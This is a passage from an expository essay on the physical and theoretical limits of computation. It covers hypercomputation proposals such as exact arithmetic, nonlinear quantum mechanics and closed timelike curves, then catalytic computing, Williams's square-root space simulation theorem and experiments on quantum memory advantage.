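One proposal from physics is to compute with exact numbers. A dial that could hold a number with unlimited digits would have unlimited memory. Arnold Schönhage showed in 1979 that a machine that could add, subtract, multiply, divide or round down any numbers in a single step could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

The power comes from how quickly the numbers grow. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so after 60 squarings the number 3 has more than 10¹⁸ binary digits. A single multiplication of numbers that long replaces a huge number of operations on individual digits. Schönhage's machine can pack all the lines of play in a long game into the digits of one number, evaluate them together and extract the answer by rounding.

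The physical objection is the holographic bound, which limits the information in any region to about 1.4 × 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of its surface. After 230 squarings, the digits would no longer fit inside a surface of one square metre. The machine would have to grow or lose digits.

Exact arithmetic also has limits if the machine can't round. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table. Each way of choosing *n* entries, one in each row and one in each column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The result means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, however exact the numbers are.

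### Nonlinear quantum mechanics

A small nonlinear term in the equations of quantum mechanics would let a computer detect signals that are far too faint for an ordinary quantum computer. The method of Abrams and Lloyd begins by checking all 2ⁿ possible answers to a problem in superposition. With a few further operations, it leaves a single quantum bit in a state proportional to

(2ⁿ − *s*)|0⟩ + *s*|1⟩,

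where *s* is the number of correct answers. If *s* is 0, the bit is exactly in state |0⟩. If *s* is 1, it differs from |0⟩ by an angle of about 1/2ⁿ, which for *n* = 100 is 8 × 10⁻³¹. Ordinary quantum operations can't widen the angle between two states, but a nonlinear one could. If each operation doubled the angle, about 100 of them would make it large enough to measure.

Aaronson shows that a quantum computer with arbitrary nonlinear operations and no errors could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE in polynomial time. It could solve no others in that time because an ordinary computer can simulate it using only a polynomial amount of memory. The ordinary computer works backwards, calculating each part of the quantum computer's state from a few parts of the state one step earlier and reusing memory as it goes.

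Errors are the main practical problem. An unwanted rotation of 10⁻²⁰ would reach full size after 67 doublings, when the signal was still about 10⁻¹⁰. The usual methods of quantum error correction don't apply, and Aaronson leaves open whether others could work. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed that most nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics would allow faster-than-light signals. Precision experiments since the late 1980s have found no sign of nonlinearity.

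A different change to quantum theory would add much less power. In hidden-variable theories, particles have definite properties that measurements do not fully reveal. Aaronson found that a computer able to read the whole history of these properties could search 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2^(n/3) steps, compared with 2^(n/2) for an ordinary quantum computer. The number of steps would still grow exponentially. Hidden-variable theories make the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics for any single moment, so no known experiment gives access to the history.

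### Time travel

A closed timelike curve is a path through space and time that returns to its own past. Some solutions of general relativity contain such paths, but nobody has found one in nature. The obvious way to compute with one is to run a program for as long as it needs, then send the answer back to the moment the program started. This could create a paradox, because the person who receives the answer might then decide not to run the program.

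The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a consistency rule prevents paradoxes by requiring whatever enters the loop in the future to match what comes out of it in the past. Probabilities make this possible. If someone goes back to prevent their own birth, the consistent outcome is that they are born with probability one half, and so go back with probability one half.

Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, worked out how much computing power this rule would give. Suppose the loop carries a computer's memory and one extra bit for the answer. On each pass, the computer runs one step of its program. When the program finishes, the computer sets the answer bit to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no" and restarts the program. The only consistent state is an even mixture of every stage of the program, all with the correct answer bit. This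 mixture would have to arise at once, so the user could read the answer after one pass, however many steps the program takes.

A computer with a time loop could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Aaronson and Watrous also proved that it could solve no others in that time, because an ordinary computer with polynomial memory can calculate the consistent state for any quantum circuit in the loop. With a time loop, classical and quantum computers would be equally powerful.

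Memory would still be the limit, because the loop has to carry the computer's whole configuration. With a time loop, the 300-bit machine from earlier could get the result of even its longest-running program almost immediately, but it still couldn't hold one paragraph of text. *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves* (2016) considers loops that can carry unlimited memory, and these could solve even the halting problem.

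### Infinite time before the answer arrives

David Malament and Mark Hogarth described spacetimes in which an observer can see the entire infinite history of another path in a finite time. The observer could leave a computer on that path to run a program forever and send a signal if the program stopped. If no signal had arrived by a certain moment, the observer would know that the program would never stop. This would solve the halting problem, which is far harder than any problem in PSPACE.

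Such spacetimes can contain naked singularities, which are points where general relativity stops giving predictions and that are not hidden inside a black hole. Aaronson considers this a relatively minor problem, because there is evidence that general relativity allows them to form. The more serious problem is that general relativity should fail near the Planck scale, so its prediction of infinite time near a singularity probably reflects a flaw in the theory. The computer's signals are also a problem, because fitting infinitely many of its years into one hour of the observer's time requires later years to arrive in ever shorter fractions of a second. The frequency and energy of the light reaching the observer would therefore increase without limit.

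Infinite time is also of limited use to a machine of fixed size, because without new input the machine eventually repeats itself. A general solution to the halting problem would need unlimited memory as well as unlimited time.

Hogarth defends studying such computers in an imaginary dialogue. One character objects that the real universe is not like these spacetimes, and the other replies that a Turing machine would not fit into a universe that collapsed after a few billion years either. Aaronson answers that theorems about Turing machines still have consequences for finite machines. For example, Stockmeyer and Meyer found a problem in logic that requires at least 10¹²⁵ gates for inputs of size 610. It is unclear whether claims about infinite computers imply anything about real ones.

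### How much weight to give the unknown

A resource that nobody has thought of could still exist despite the failure of these proposals, so a forecast has to give that possibility some weight. In the 90 years since Turing's paper, one new physical resource, quantum computing, has been discovered. If such discoveries came at random and at that average rate, the chance of another in the next 50 years would be about 43%. But one discovery is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% range for that chance runs from about 1% to 95%.

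Aaronson suggests that the hardness of NP-complete problems might eventually become a physical principle, like the second law of thermodynamics or the rule that no signal travels faster than light. Physicists could then treat a theory that made these problems easy as probably wrong, which would justify giving very little weight to the possibility of an unknown resource that did the same. But many computer scientists once assumed a similar principle, that no realistic machine could be more than polynomially faster than an ordinary computer, until Shor's result gave them a strong reason to doubt it.

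New discoveries in physics can also reduce how much computation appears possible. Newton's laws put no limit on how fast signals travel or how finely positions can be distinguished, so in principle they allow infinitely precise numbers. Relativity and quantum mechanics ruled out both unlimited speed and unlimited precision, and quantum computing recovers only part of the lost computing power. Anyone who counts on undiscovered effects to raise the limits should therefore allow that some may lower them.

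A large surprise in mathematics can lower an expert's confidence in a belief without overturning it, if many independent results support that belief. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, or from odds of about 32 to 1 down to 19 to 1. He raised it to 96%, or 24 to 1, after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

How much weight this view deserves also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) accepts that some theories allow infinite computation in finite time, but he sees "severe barriers" in modern physics and expects inward growth to stop when computation per unit of matter reaches its maximum. That limit is still so far off that the next few decades of progress do not require a new computational resource, and one discovered tomorrow might not help in that time. Shor's algorithm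 is 32 years old, and nobody has yet built a quantum computer large enough to factor the numbers that protect online banking.

The possibility of undiscovered computational resources deserves more weight over millions of years, which makes Olson's assumption that no civilization will overturn known physics less secure. But most of the resources theorists have imagined would save time. Of the four proposals from physics, only infinitely precise numbers would replace memory, and the holographic bound rules them out. None of the four would remove the need for a backup copy on a second machine in case the first is destroyed.

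## Whether a fixed memory can do more work

No known law of physics allows unlimited memory in a limited space, but a machine might still do more with the memory it has. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) stresses that a program can reuse memory but not time. Ordinary programs reuse a memory cell only when they no longer need its contents. Catalytic computing also uses cells whose contents are still needed, then restores those contents afterward.

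### Why full memory looked useless

The idea grew out of a puzzle called tree evaluation, which Stephen Cook, Pierre McKenzie and three colleagues published in 2010. The puzzle is arranged like a tournament bracket, in which each match combines two values into one using a table that can differ from match to match. The task is to find the value the final produces. A program has to remember the result of one half of the bracket while it works out the other half, and the same is true within each half. With 100 rounds and 100-bit values, it has to store about 100 × 100 = 10,000 bits.

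Cook and McKenzie suspected that no program could do much better, because memory that holds a result seems unavailable for anything else. They offered $100 to anyone who proved them wrong.

Quanta Magazine's *Catalytic Computing Taps the Full Power of a Full Hard Drive* describes what followed. Michal Koucký heard about the problem in 2011 and set out to prove that full memory is useless for further computation. Suppose a computer has an extra drive full of family photos. A program may alter the photos while it runs, but must put every bit back. The program has to work for any set of photos, and it can't keep a list of its changes because the list would take up free memory. Koucký took the question to Harry Buhrman's group in Amsterdam, who also expected to prove the drive useless but couldn't. Some months later, Buhrman and Richard Cleve found a way to use it, and they published the result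 with their colleagues in 2014.

### Multiplying with borrowed memory

Suppose a program has to multiply 2 by 3 using three registers, which are small pieces of memory that hold one number each. All three are full. They contain 5, 7 and 11, but the program doesn't know this. The method relies on the fact that

(5 + 2)(7 + 3) − 5(7 + 3) − (5 + 2)7 + 5 · 7 = 70 − 50 − 49 + 35 = 6.

The program adds these four products to register C one at a time, changing registers A and B as it goes.

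| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Add A × B to C | 5 | 7 | 46 |
| Add 2 to A, then subtract A × B from C | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| Add 3 to B, then add A × B to C | 7 | 10 | 67 |
| Subtract 2 from A, then subtract A × B from C | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Subtract 3 from B | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Registers A and B end as they began, and C has risen by 6, the product of the inputs. The unknown contents cancel, so any other starting numbers would also have given a rise of 6. Running the procedure again with the signs reversed would restore C as well. (In practice the numbers wrap around at a fixed size, like the hours on a clock, so that none outgrows its register.)

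This is inefficient for a single multiplication, since it takes four multiplications to do the work of one. It becomes useful when the inputs are the results of earlier multiplications, because the program never has to store the 2 or the 3. To add 2 to register A, it runs the same procedure one level down, with B and C as the borrowed registers and A as the place for the result. Three registers are therefore enough for any number of levels, although the program also needs about two bits per level to keep track of its place. An ordinary program would have to store an unfinished result at every level.

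The catalytic program takes more time because each multiplication needs each of its two inputs twice, once to add and once to subtract. Every extra level therefore multiplies the work by four instead of two. With 20 levels, an ordinary program reads about a million inputs once each, while the catalytic program makes about a trillion reads.

### What a full drive adds

*Collapsing Catalytic Classes* (Koucký, Mertz and colleagues, 2025) allows a catalytic machine *s* bits of free memory and up to 2^*s* bits of full memory. In catalytic logspace, the version theorists study most, the free memory is proportional to log *n* and the full memory is polynomial in *n*.

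Such a machine can determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. For a network with a million junctions, marking every junction visited takes a million bits. Savitch's method needs only about 400 bits but could take more than 10¹²⁰ steps. The catalytic method runs in polynomial time and needs a fixed multiple of 20 free bits. But it also needs a full memory that may be much larger than the million bits it saves, so it helps only when a large drive has almost no free space.

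Researchers have since reduced how much full memory some tasks require. *Catalytic space-efficient algorithms for Distance and Determinant*, a 2026 paper, gives methods that use full memory growing almost in proportion to *n* for determinants and more slowly than *n* for distances in a network.

A large full drive can also make other resources redundant. Koucký and colleagues proved that a catalytic logspace machine gains nothing from guessing correctly or from making random choices. For ordinary machines, the best guarantee they knew of was Savitch's theorem, which removes the need for guessing by squaring the memory. The unproven conjecture L = BPL would rule out a benefit from random choices for ordinary machines with logarithmic memory.

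For years, the evidence that full memory adds any power depended on unproved assumptions. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) proves, without those assumptions, that full memory adds power to very small machines. The paper describes a problem that a machine can solve with free memory proportional to log log *n* and full memory proportional to log *n*, but not with the free memory alone. For an input of a billion symbols, those amounts are fixed multiples of about 5 and 30 bits.

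As far as is currently known, catalytic logspace could contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, or only problems that many processors working in parallel could solve in about (log *n*)² steps (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026, *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*).

### Cook and Mertz's method

Stephen Cook's son James, a software engineer, spent years trying to apply catalytic methods to his father's problem. In 2019 he met Ian Mertz, a graduate student with the same interest, and a year later they won the $100 with a method that needed slightly less memory than the conjectured minimum. In 2023 they found a method that needed far less memory.

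The matches in a tree evaluation problem use arbitrary tables rather than multiplication, so Cook and Mertz rewrite each table as a sum of products of bits. Some of these products have many factors, which is a problem because the simple trick needs four combinations for two factors but 2²⁰, or about a million, for 20.

Their solution is to multiply the unknown contents of the registers by a number ω and repeat the calculation. All the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, and ω is chosen so that multiplying by it *m* times has no net effect. For two registers containing *a* and *b*, and inputs *x* and *y*,

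(1/*m*) × Σ (ω^*j* *a* + *x*)(ω^*j* *b* + *y*) = *xy*,

where *j* runs from 1 to *m*. Every unwanted term contains ω^*j* or ω^(2*j*), and these powers add up to zero over a full cycle. The same formula works for any number of factors smaller than *m*, so a product of 20 factors takes 22 repetitions instead of a million combinations.

Memory for a tree evaluation problem of size *n* then grows as log *n* × log log *n*, compared with (log *n*)² for the ordinary method. *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (Asadi and Cleve, 2026) gives enough detail to work out an example. For the bracket with 100 rounds and 100-bit values, the registers take about 2,400 bits and the program needs roughly another 1,000 to track its position. Together, that is about a third of the 10,000 bits the ordinary method uses. But the number of steps rises from around 10³⁰ to more than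 10²⁹⁰, because the program stores so little that it must keep recalculating the same values. For a bracket with 20 rounds and 20-bit values, the method saves no memory.

### Williams's theorem

A bracket with 100 rounds is far too large to write down, but a program can work out each part of it when needed. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, used this to turn almost any long computation into a tree evaluation problem. He proved that whatever a Turing machine with several tapes can do in *t* steps, another can do with memory proportional to

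√(*t* log *t*).

The best previous result, from 1975, was *t*/log *t*. Ignoring constant factors, for a computation of a trillion steps the old formula gives 25 billion bits and the new one gives 6.3 million, less than a megabyte. Williams writes that researchers had apparently believed for decades that no such saving was possible.

The proof starts by dividing the computation into periods of *b* steps and each tape into blocks of *b* cells. A Turing machine moves at most one cell per step, so it can visit only a few blocks in one period. What it does in that period depends on its state at the end of the previous period and on what those blocks contained when it last left them. Their contents depend on a few earlier periods, and so on back to the start. These dependencies form a tree with the last period at the top, *t*/*b* levels, and about *b* bits of information at each node.

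Evaluating the tree in the ordinary way would mean storing *b* bits at each of *t*/*b* levels, which adds up to *t* bits and saves nothing. Cook and Mertz's method needs memory proportional to only

*b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*.

Longer periods increase the first term and shorter ones increase the second. The two balance when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*), which gives the theorem. The program has no advance record of which blocks the machine will visit, so it tries every possible pattern of movement in turn, and a built-in check rejects the wrong ones.

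The theorem's method saves memory by taking an enormous amount of time. Henzinger and colleagues put the running time at 2 raised to a multiple of √(*t* log *t*). If that multiple were 1, the number of steps needed to repeat a trillion-step computation in under a megabyte would have almost two million digits.

Williams's result also shows that memory is more powerful than time, in that some problems a machine can solve with memory proportional to *n* take it nearly *n*² steps. Aaronson points out in *Ryan Williams strikes again* that if the argument could be repeated to raise the exponent indefinitely, it would prove P ≠ PSPACE, meaning that polynomial memory can solve problems that polynomial time can't.

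### Results from 2026

Williams's proof doesn't cover every program on a real computer, because a real computer can jump to any memory address in one step. In *b* steps it could read from *b* scattered places, which would give the tree too many branches. A result from OpenAI covers these programs indirectly. Henzinger and colleagues report that it reduces the memory for a *t*-step computation on a one-tape machine to about *t*^(2/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. A one-tape machine can simulate *t* steps of a real computer in about *t*² steps, so the same work can be done in about (*t*²)^(2/5) = *t*^(4/5) bits of memory. For a trillion steps, that is about 4 billion bits. Williams (2026), in *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity*, mentions forthcoming work with Danil Sibgatullin that also goes beyond machines with several tapes.

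Other researchers have tried to make tree evaluation faster. Asadi and Cleve store some intermediate results, instead of recalculating them, by adding them to registers that are already full. Henzinger and colleagues borrow a method from cryptography that hides data by adding random numbers to it, much as a catalytic program adds its results to unknown data. The table compares the main methods, leaving out constant and smaller factors. The symbol ε stands for any positive number, however small.

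| Method | Free memory | Full memory | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (log *n*)² | none | polynomial |
| Cook and Mertz, 2020 | log *n* | √*n* | polynomial |
| Cook and Mertz, 2023 | log *n* × log log *n* | none | *n*^(log log *n*) |
| Henzinger and colleagues | log *n* | 2^((log *n*)^ε) | polynomial |
| Asadi and Cleve | log *n* | (log *n*)^(1+ε) | polynomial |

Asadi and Cleve's method is the first that runs in polynomial time with total memory well below (log *n*)². A smaller ε saves more memory but takes longer, because the running time is roughly *n*^(1/ε) multiplied by a fixed power of *n*. With ε = 0.1, the running time is more than *n*¹⁰.

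Faster tree evaluation does little to make Williams's theorem practical, because the trees are exponentially large. The method of Henzinger and colleagues reduces the running time for a *t*-step computation only to 2 raised to a multiple of √*t*. It also requires a full memory that grows faster than any power of *t*, and so eventually far exceeds the most memory the original computation could have used.

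### Why more memory still helps

The space hierarchy theorem shows that a machine with more memory can solve more problems, no matter how cleverly programs use the memory they have. If one memory allowance grows faster than another as inputs get longer, some problem can be solved within the larger allowance but not within the smaller. In an introduction to Williams's *Juris Hartmanis (1928-2022)* (2022), Aaronson credits Hartmanis and Stearns with proving the theorem in 1965, along with a similar one about time.

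The proof constructs such a problem. A machine with the larger allowance takes a program's text as input, runs the program on that text, stops it if it exceeds the smaller allowance or goes into a loop, and gives the opposite answer. Every program that stays within the smaller allowance therefore disagrees with the machine on at least one input, so none of them solves the problem. Nobody would want to solve this problem for its own sake, but the theorem rules out any method that would let a small memory do everything a larger one can.

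The theorem still applies to catalytic memory, because catalytic memory is never better than the same amount of blank memory. A program with blank memory can fill it with arbitrary data and run the catalytic method. The full memory also has its own mass and volume. If a computer's memory is 99% full, catalytic methods could at most make all of it as useful as free memory. That would be a one-time hundredfold gain, or fewer than seven doublings.

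Catalytic programs are also limited in how long they can run. Two runs on the same input that start with different data on the drive can never pass through the same configuration. If they did, they would continue identically and leave the same data behind, so at least one would have failed to restore its drive. With *s* free bits (including those that record the machine's place in its program and its memory) and *c* full ones, 2^*c* possible starting contents have to share 2^(*s*+*c*) configurations, so the average run can last at most 2^*s* steps. With 40 free bits, that is about a trillion steps, however big the drive is. A machine with 40 free bits and no drive has the same limit, because after that many steps it must repeat itself. A full drive can therefore make each step more useful without raising the limit on the average run.

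According to *Lossy Catalytic Computation* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2024), the 2014 paper proved that an ordinary computer that makes random choices can solve every catalytic logspace problem in polynomial time on average, without ever giving a wrong answer.

### Borrowed memory as a new resource

Catalytic computing easily meets one requirement for a new resource, since it runs on ordinary computers. It can also let a machine with no free memory solve problems it otherwise couldn't, provided it has enough time. But the gain stops growing once the program is using all of the machine's memory. And unlike proposals to store more in quantum states, catalytic methods don't change how much a memory cell can hold.

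Borrowing memory is also risky. If the power fails halfway through, the photos stay scrambled, and the owner needs a backup to recover them. That backup would take up as much memory as the program borrowed. Gupta and colleagues describe a way to repair small errors without a backup. Before it starts, the program treats the contents of the drive as one huge number, divides it by a suitable prime and stores the remainder. Afterwards it tries flipping a few bits at a time until the remainder matches the stored one. They use this method to prove that a catalytic logspace machine can't solve more problems when it is allowed to leave a fixed number of bits wrong. On a one-terabyte drive with two wrong bits, though, the program might have to try about 3 × 10²⁵ pairs.

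AI developers already trade time for memory in a simpler way. Training a neural network takes a forward pass through its layers, then a backward pass that uses each layer's results in reverse order. Developers training a 100-layer network could store all 100 sets of results, or they could store every tenth set and recalculate the others ten at a time, which requires room for only about 20 sets. Recalculating adds one extra forward pass, or about a third more computation. The trade is useful because the extra time is small and predictable, whereas Williams's method would take longer than the age of the universe for any computation of practical size.

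Williams's theorem also would not reduce most of the memory a large model needs. Neural networks mostly read memory in a fixed order, and Williams notes that his result extends to programs whose reading order is easy to calculate in advance. But the theorem reduces only working memory, not the memory that holds the input, and a trained model's parameters are part of the input when it answers a question. A trillion 16-bit parameters take up two terabytes, and the machine would still need all of it. A catalytic program could in principle borrow that memory while the model was idle, but copying the parameters to a cheaper drive and back would be much simpler.

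## Whether quantum states provide more room in the same space

Quantum memory seems to offer more room than borrowed memory, because describing a quantum state can take exponentially more numbers than the device has parts. If a computer could use all those numbers freely, a small quantum memory could replace an enormous ordinary one.

### What fifty qubits hold

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. It is a physical system, such as a single atom, with two states that a measurement can tell apart, |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also be in a combination of the two,

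*a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩,

where *a* and *b* are complex numbers known as amplitudes. A measurement gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|², and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result.

Measuring two qubits has four possible results, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their joint state has an amplitude for each. Each additional qubit doubles the number of amplitudes, so *n* qubits have 2ⁿ. Qubits that have never interacted need only two amplitudes each. The full list is necessary when qubits are entangled, meaning that their joint state cannot be described one qubit at a time.

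Fifty qubits have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, storing them all would take 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. In *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite*, Aaronson recalls people calling 40 qubits the practical limit for simulation on an ordinary computer. He thought 50 would be "only a thousand times harder", and researchers later simulated 50 qubits with a lot of computing power and some clever tricks.

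Fifty qubits still cannot replace an 18-petabyte drive, because measuring them gives only 50 zeros and ones and destroys the original amplitudes. Quantum theory also rules out copying an unknown state to measure it again. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that *n* qubits can deliver at most *n* bits of information, however they are encoded or measured. A closely related bound limits the chance of correctly reading back one of *N* equally likely messages stored in *n* qubits to at most 2ⁿ/*N*. For a 60-bit message in 50 qubits, that is about one in a thousand, which is no better than storing 50 of the bits and guessing the other ten. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how Holevo's theorem prevents small quantum systems from storing large databases.

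### Complexity that grows without added matter

A fixed number of qubits can nevertheless reach states of very high quantum circuit complexity, the gate count introduced earlier as a measure of structural complexity. In a circuit that starts with 50 qubits all set to zero, each two-qubit gate can act on any of 1,225 pairs. With eight kinds of gate, each step offers about 10,000 choices, so circuits of *G* gates can produce at most 10,000^*G* states. The number of noticeably different 50-qubit states has hundreds of trillions of digits, so most of them take more than 10¹⁴ gates to produce.

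Brown and Susskind (2017), in *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity*, conjecture what happens to the complexity of *K* interacting qubits that nobody disturbs. In suitable units it grows as

*C*(*t*) = *Kt*

for a time exponential in *K*, then levels off at a maximum that is also exponential in *K*. They compare this with a gas escaping from the corner of a room. The gas reaches its maximum entropy in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of molecules. The complexity of *K* qubits behaves like the entropy of an ordinary system with 2^*K* moving parts, so it takes far longer to reach its maximum.

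Brown and Susskind did not prove their conjecture, but theorists have since made progress by studying random circuits, in which each step applies a randomly chosen gate. The hard part is ruling out shortcuts, because a billion random gates might have the same effect as a few hundred well-chosen ones. Brandão, Chemissany and colleagues (2019), in *Models of quantum complexity growth*, proved that complexity keeps growing in such circuits, though in general they could guarantee only a slower rate than conjectured. *Linear growth of quantum circuit complexity* (2021) proved growth at the conjectured rate for circuits that must reproduce an operation exactly, but left open whether a shorter circuit could approximate it.

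*One Gate at a Time* (Li, 2026) closes most of that gap. After *T* random gates on *n* qubits, the number of gates needed to reproduce the result within a fixed error is almost certainly at least a constant times *T*/log *T*, for every *T* up to 4ⁿ. The proof formalizes the idea that each random gate usually moves the circuit in a new direction. The space of possible operations is so large that the circuit rarely comes close to an operation it could have reached with fewer gates. For 50 qubits at a billion gates per second, 4ⁿ gates would take 40 trillion years. That figure applies to the complexity of the whole operation. The complexity of the state would level off after about two weeks, because no 50-qubit state needs many more than 2⁵⁰ gates. Random circuits are also only a model, and the original conjecture about systems with unchanging laws remains unproved.

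Much of the interest in this growth comes from black holes. A black hole settles down quickly when seen from outside, but general relativity predicts that the region behind its horizon keeps growing. Physicists wanted to know what in the quantum description could keep growing for as long. Brown and Susskind propose that it is complexity, which they take to be proportional to the volume of spacetime behind the horizon. Their calculation is for a black hole in anti-de Sitter space, a model universe that has a boundary and differs from the real one. If the idea holds more generally, a black hole gains room inside without getting larger outside. But the number of distinct states it can be in stays the same, so the extra room does not let it store more information.

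### The resource is what remains to be spent

The growing complexity is also a poor source of computing power. Brown and Susskind call black holes "the most useless" computers in nature, because gravity chooses the gates and no user can. They argue that the useful resource is the gap between a system's complexity and the most it could have,

uncomplexity = *C*_max − *C*.

A computer whose qubits have reached maximum complexity can do no more useful computation with them. No measurement of reasonable size can distinguish its state from random noise, even after any reasonable number of further gates. A computer that starts with every qubit at 0 has the most capacity for useful computation. Brown and Susskind compare this second computer to a compressed gas, which can drive a turbine, and the first to the same gas after it has filled the room.

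Adding a single clean qubit, one in the definite state |0⟩, doubles the maximum complexity and makes the exhausted computer useful again. For example, it can estimate the trace of an operation *G*, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal of the table that describes it. For 50 qubits, the diagonal has 10¹⁵ entries. The computer puts the clean qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1, applies *G* to the other 50 only in the part where the clean qubit is 1, recombines the two parts and measures the clean qubit. If *t* is the real part of the trace divided by 2⁵⁰, the result is 0 with probability

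(1 + *t*) / 2.

Ten thousand repetitions, each with a fresh clean qubit, give *t* to within about 0.01. The high complexity of the other 50 qubits doesn't help, because the method works just as well if they are in a completely random state.

Quantum computers need clean qubits for more than this one trick. *The Space Just Above One Clean Qubit* (2024) studies a somewhat stronger model that has many of the known advantages of quantum computers but, unlike a full quantum computer, gains nothing on unstructured search. Waiting for complexity to build up therefore makes a quantum computer worse, but the computer can easily restore its simplicity by resetting its qubits to 0 at the end of each calculation. The Landauer minimum for resetting 50 qubits at room temperature is only about 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

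### Storing the answer to a question nobody has asked yet

The amplitudes are useful in a different way when a machine has to store data before it receives the question. In the Hidden Matching task, the machine first receives 2⁵⁰ labels, each 0 or 1. It later receives a grouping of the label positions into pairs, and it must output any one pair and whether the two labels in that pair match.

Fifty qubits are enough. The machine prepares a state in which every position *v* has an amplitude of the same size, positive if its label is 0 and negative if its label is 1:

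(1/√*N*) × Σ (−1)^(*x*_*v*) |*v*⟩, with *N* = 2⁵⁰.

When the pairs arrive, the quantum machine makes a measurement that selects one pair at random and shows whether its two signs agree. It learns nothing about any other label, so it respects Holevo's limit. An ordinary machine has to decide in advance which labels to keep. It needs about √*N* of them to have a reasonable chance of holding both labels of some pair, for the same reason that a group of a few dozen people is likely to include two who share a birthday. Here that is about 34 million bits, ignoring constant factors.

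### A test with twelve qubits

Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, tested this kind of saving on a real machine. For Hidden Matching, the provable gap is too small to show up on today's noisy hardware, so they devised a harder task. The machine first receives a description of a random 12-qubit state. Later it receives a random measurement to perform on that state and must produce a likely result. Only what the machine stores in between counts as memory.

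The measurement has 2¹² = 4,096 possible results. A machine scores 4,096*p* − 1 for giving a result that had probability *p*. Random guesses average 0 and a perfect quantum computer averages about 1. The team ran 10,000 trials on Quantinuum's H1-1, which uses electrically charged atoms as qubits, and got an average score of 0.427. They proved that any ordinary machine, whatever algorithm it uses, needs at least 78 bits of memory to match that score, or at least 62 bits after a generous allowance for statistical error. They also showed that 382 bits are enough.

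This is strong evidence that the amplitudes can replace some ordinary memory, but the saving is tiny in practice. 382 bits hold only about 48 characters of text, and the control hardware for the measurements sat several metres from the quantum processor. Kretschmer and colleagues also mention two loopholes. The random measurements were chosen before the machine prepared its states, so in principle the states could have depended on them. The atoms might also have stored information in ways that a 12-qubit description leaves out. A larger experiment would make the second explanation less plausible, because an ordinary machine would need at least 1.1 million bits to match a nearly perfect score with 26 qubits.

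Jain and Kundu (2026) object in *Quantum information advantage based on Bell inequalities* that the proof concerns truly random states, which take exponentially many gates to prepare, whereas the experiment used much simpler circuits. The objection seems weak at 12 qubits, because the team trained each circuit to imitate a random state and the lower limit applies to any device that reaches the score. It becomes stronger as the number of qubits grows, because simple circuits can no longer imitate random states well. Jain and Kundu's alternative needs only simple gates, but it measures how much the memory reveals about the first input. It stores at least as many qubits as an ordinary machine would need bits, so it would not save any room.

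Anselm, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal and Verifiable Quantum Advantages in Communication Complexity* that for some tasks an ordinary machine needs a number of bits proportional to 2ⁿ to replace *n* qubits, and that no task can require more. For yes-or-no questions, the most is about 2^(*n*/2). They also show that an exponential saving in memory requires an exponentially long preparation, because an ordinary machine can store the list of gates that prepares the quantum state instead. For a circuit of *G* gates, that list takes roughly *G* log *n* bits. In the 26-qubit experiment, specifying a gate might take 12 bits, so saving 1.1 million bits would take at least 90,000 gates. At H1-1's error rate, a circuit of that length would have about 50 errors.

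### Data that goes past only once

Long preparation matters less when the machine has to read a lot of data anyway. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small quantum computer can learn from a stream of examples, discarding each after one use. Suppose an unknown function gives a yes-or-no answer for each of *N* possible inputs, and each example shows a random input with its answer. Each time the answer is yes, the computer rotates that input's amplitude by a tiny angle. After enough examples, the rotations for every such input add up to about half a turn, which reverses the sign of its amplitude. The error is proportional to *N*/*M*, where *M* is the number of examples. For a million inputs, the computer needs only 20 qubits to hold all the signs at once.

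A quantum algorithm can then use these signs to extract an answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that for several tasks, including classification, a quantum computer whose size grows as a power of log *N* can succeed where an ordinary machine given the same number of examples cannot, even with memory proportional to *N*^0.99. They estimate that on real film reviews and genetic data, fewer than 60 qubits could replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers, depending on the method used for comparison.

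Those figures come from simulations, and the competing methods were general-purpose, so a specialized method might do better. The qubits are also logical qubits, each made of many physical qubits that protect it against errors. The advantage disappears if an ordinary computer has enough memory to store the whole data set. It can then finish in a comparable time, and perhaps sooner, because its gates are faster.

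In *Realization of a Quantum Streaming Algorithm on Long-lived Trapped-ion Qubits* (2025), Niroula, Chakrabarti and colleagues ran a version of Hidden Matching on Quantinuum's newer Helios machine, which received the data over a network while its qubits waited. The largest run had 32 labels, and errors were too frequent for any real saving in memory. Niroula and colleagues estimate that qubits protected from errors would start to save memory at between 10¹¹ and 10¹² labels. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) extrapolates from simulations of another streaming task to a trillion sites.

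| Source | Quantum memory | Ordinary memory for the same task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kretschmer and colleagues | 12 physical qubits | 62 to 382 bits | experiment |
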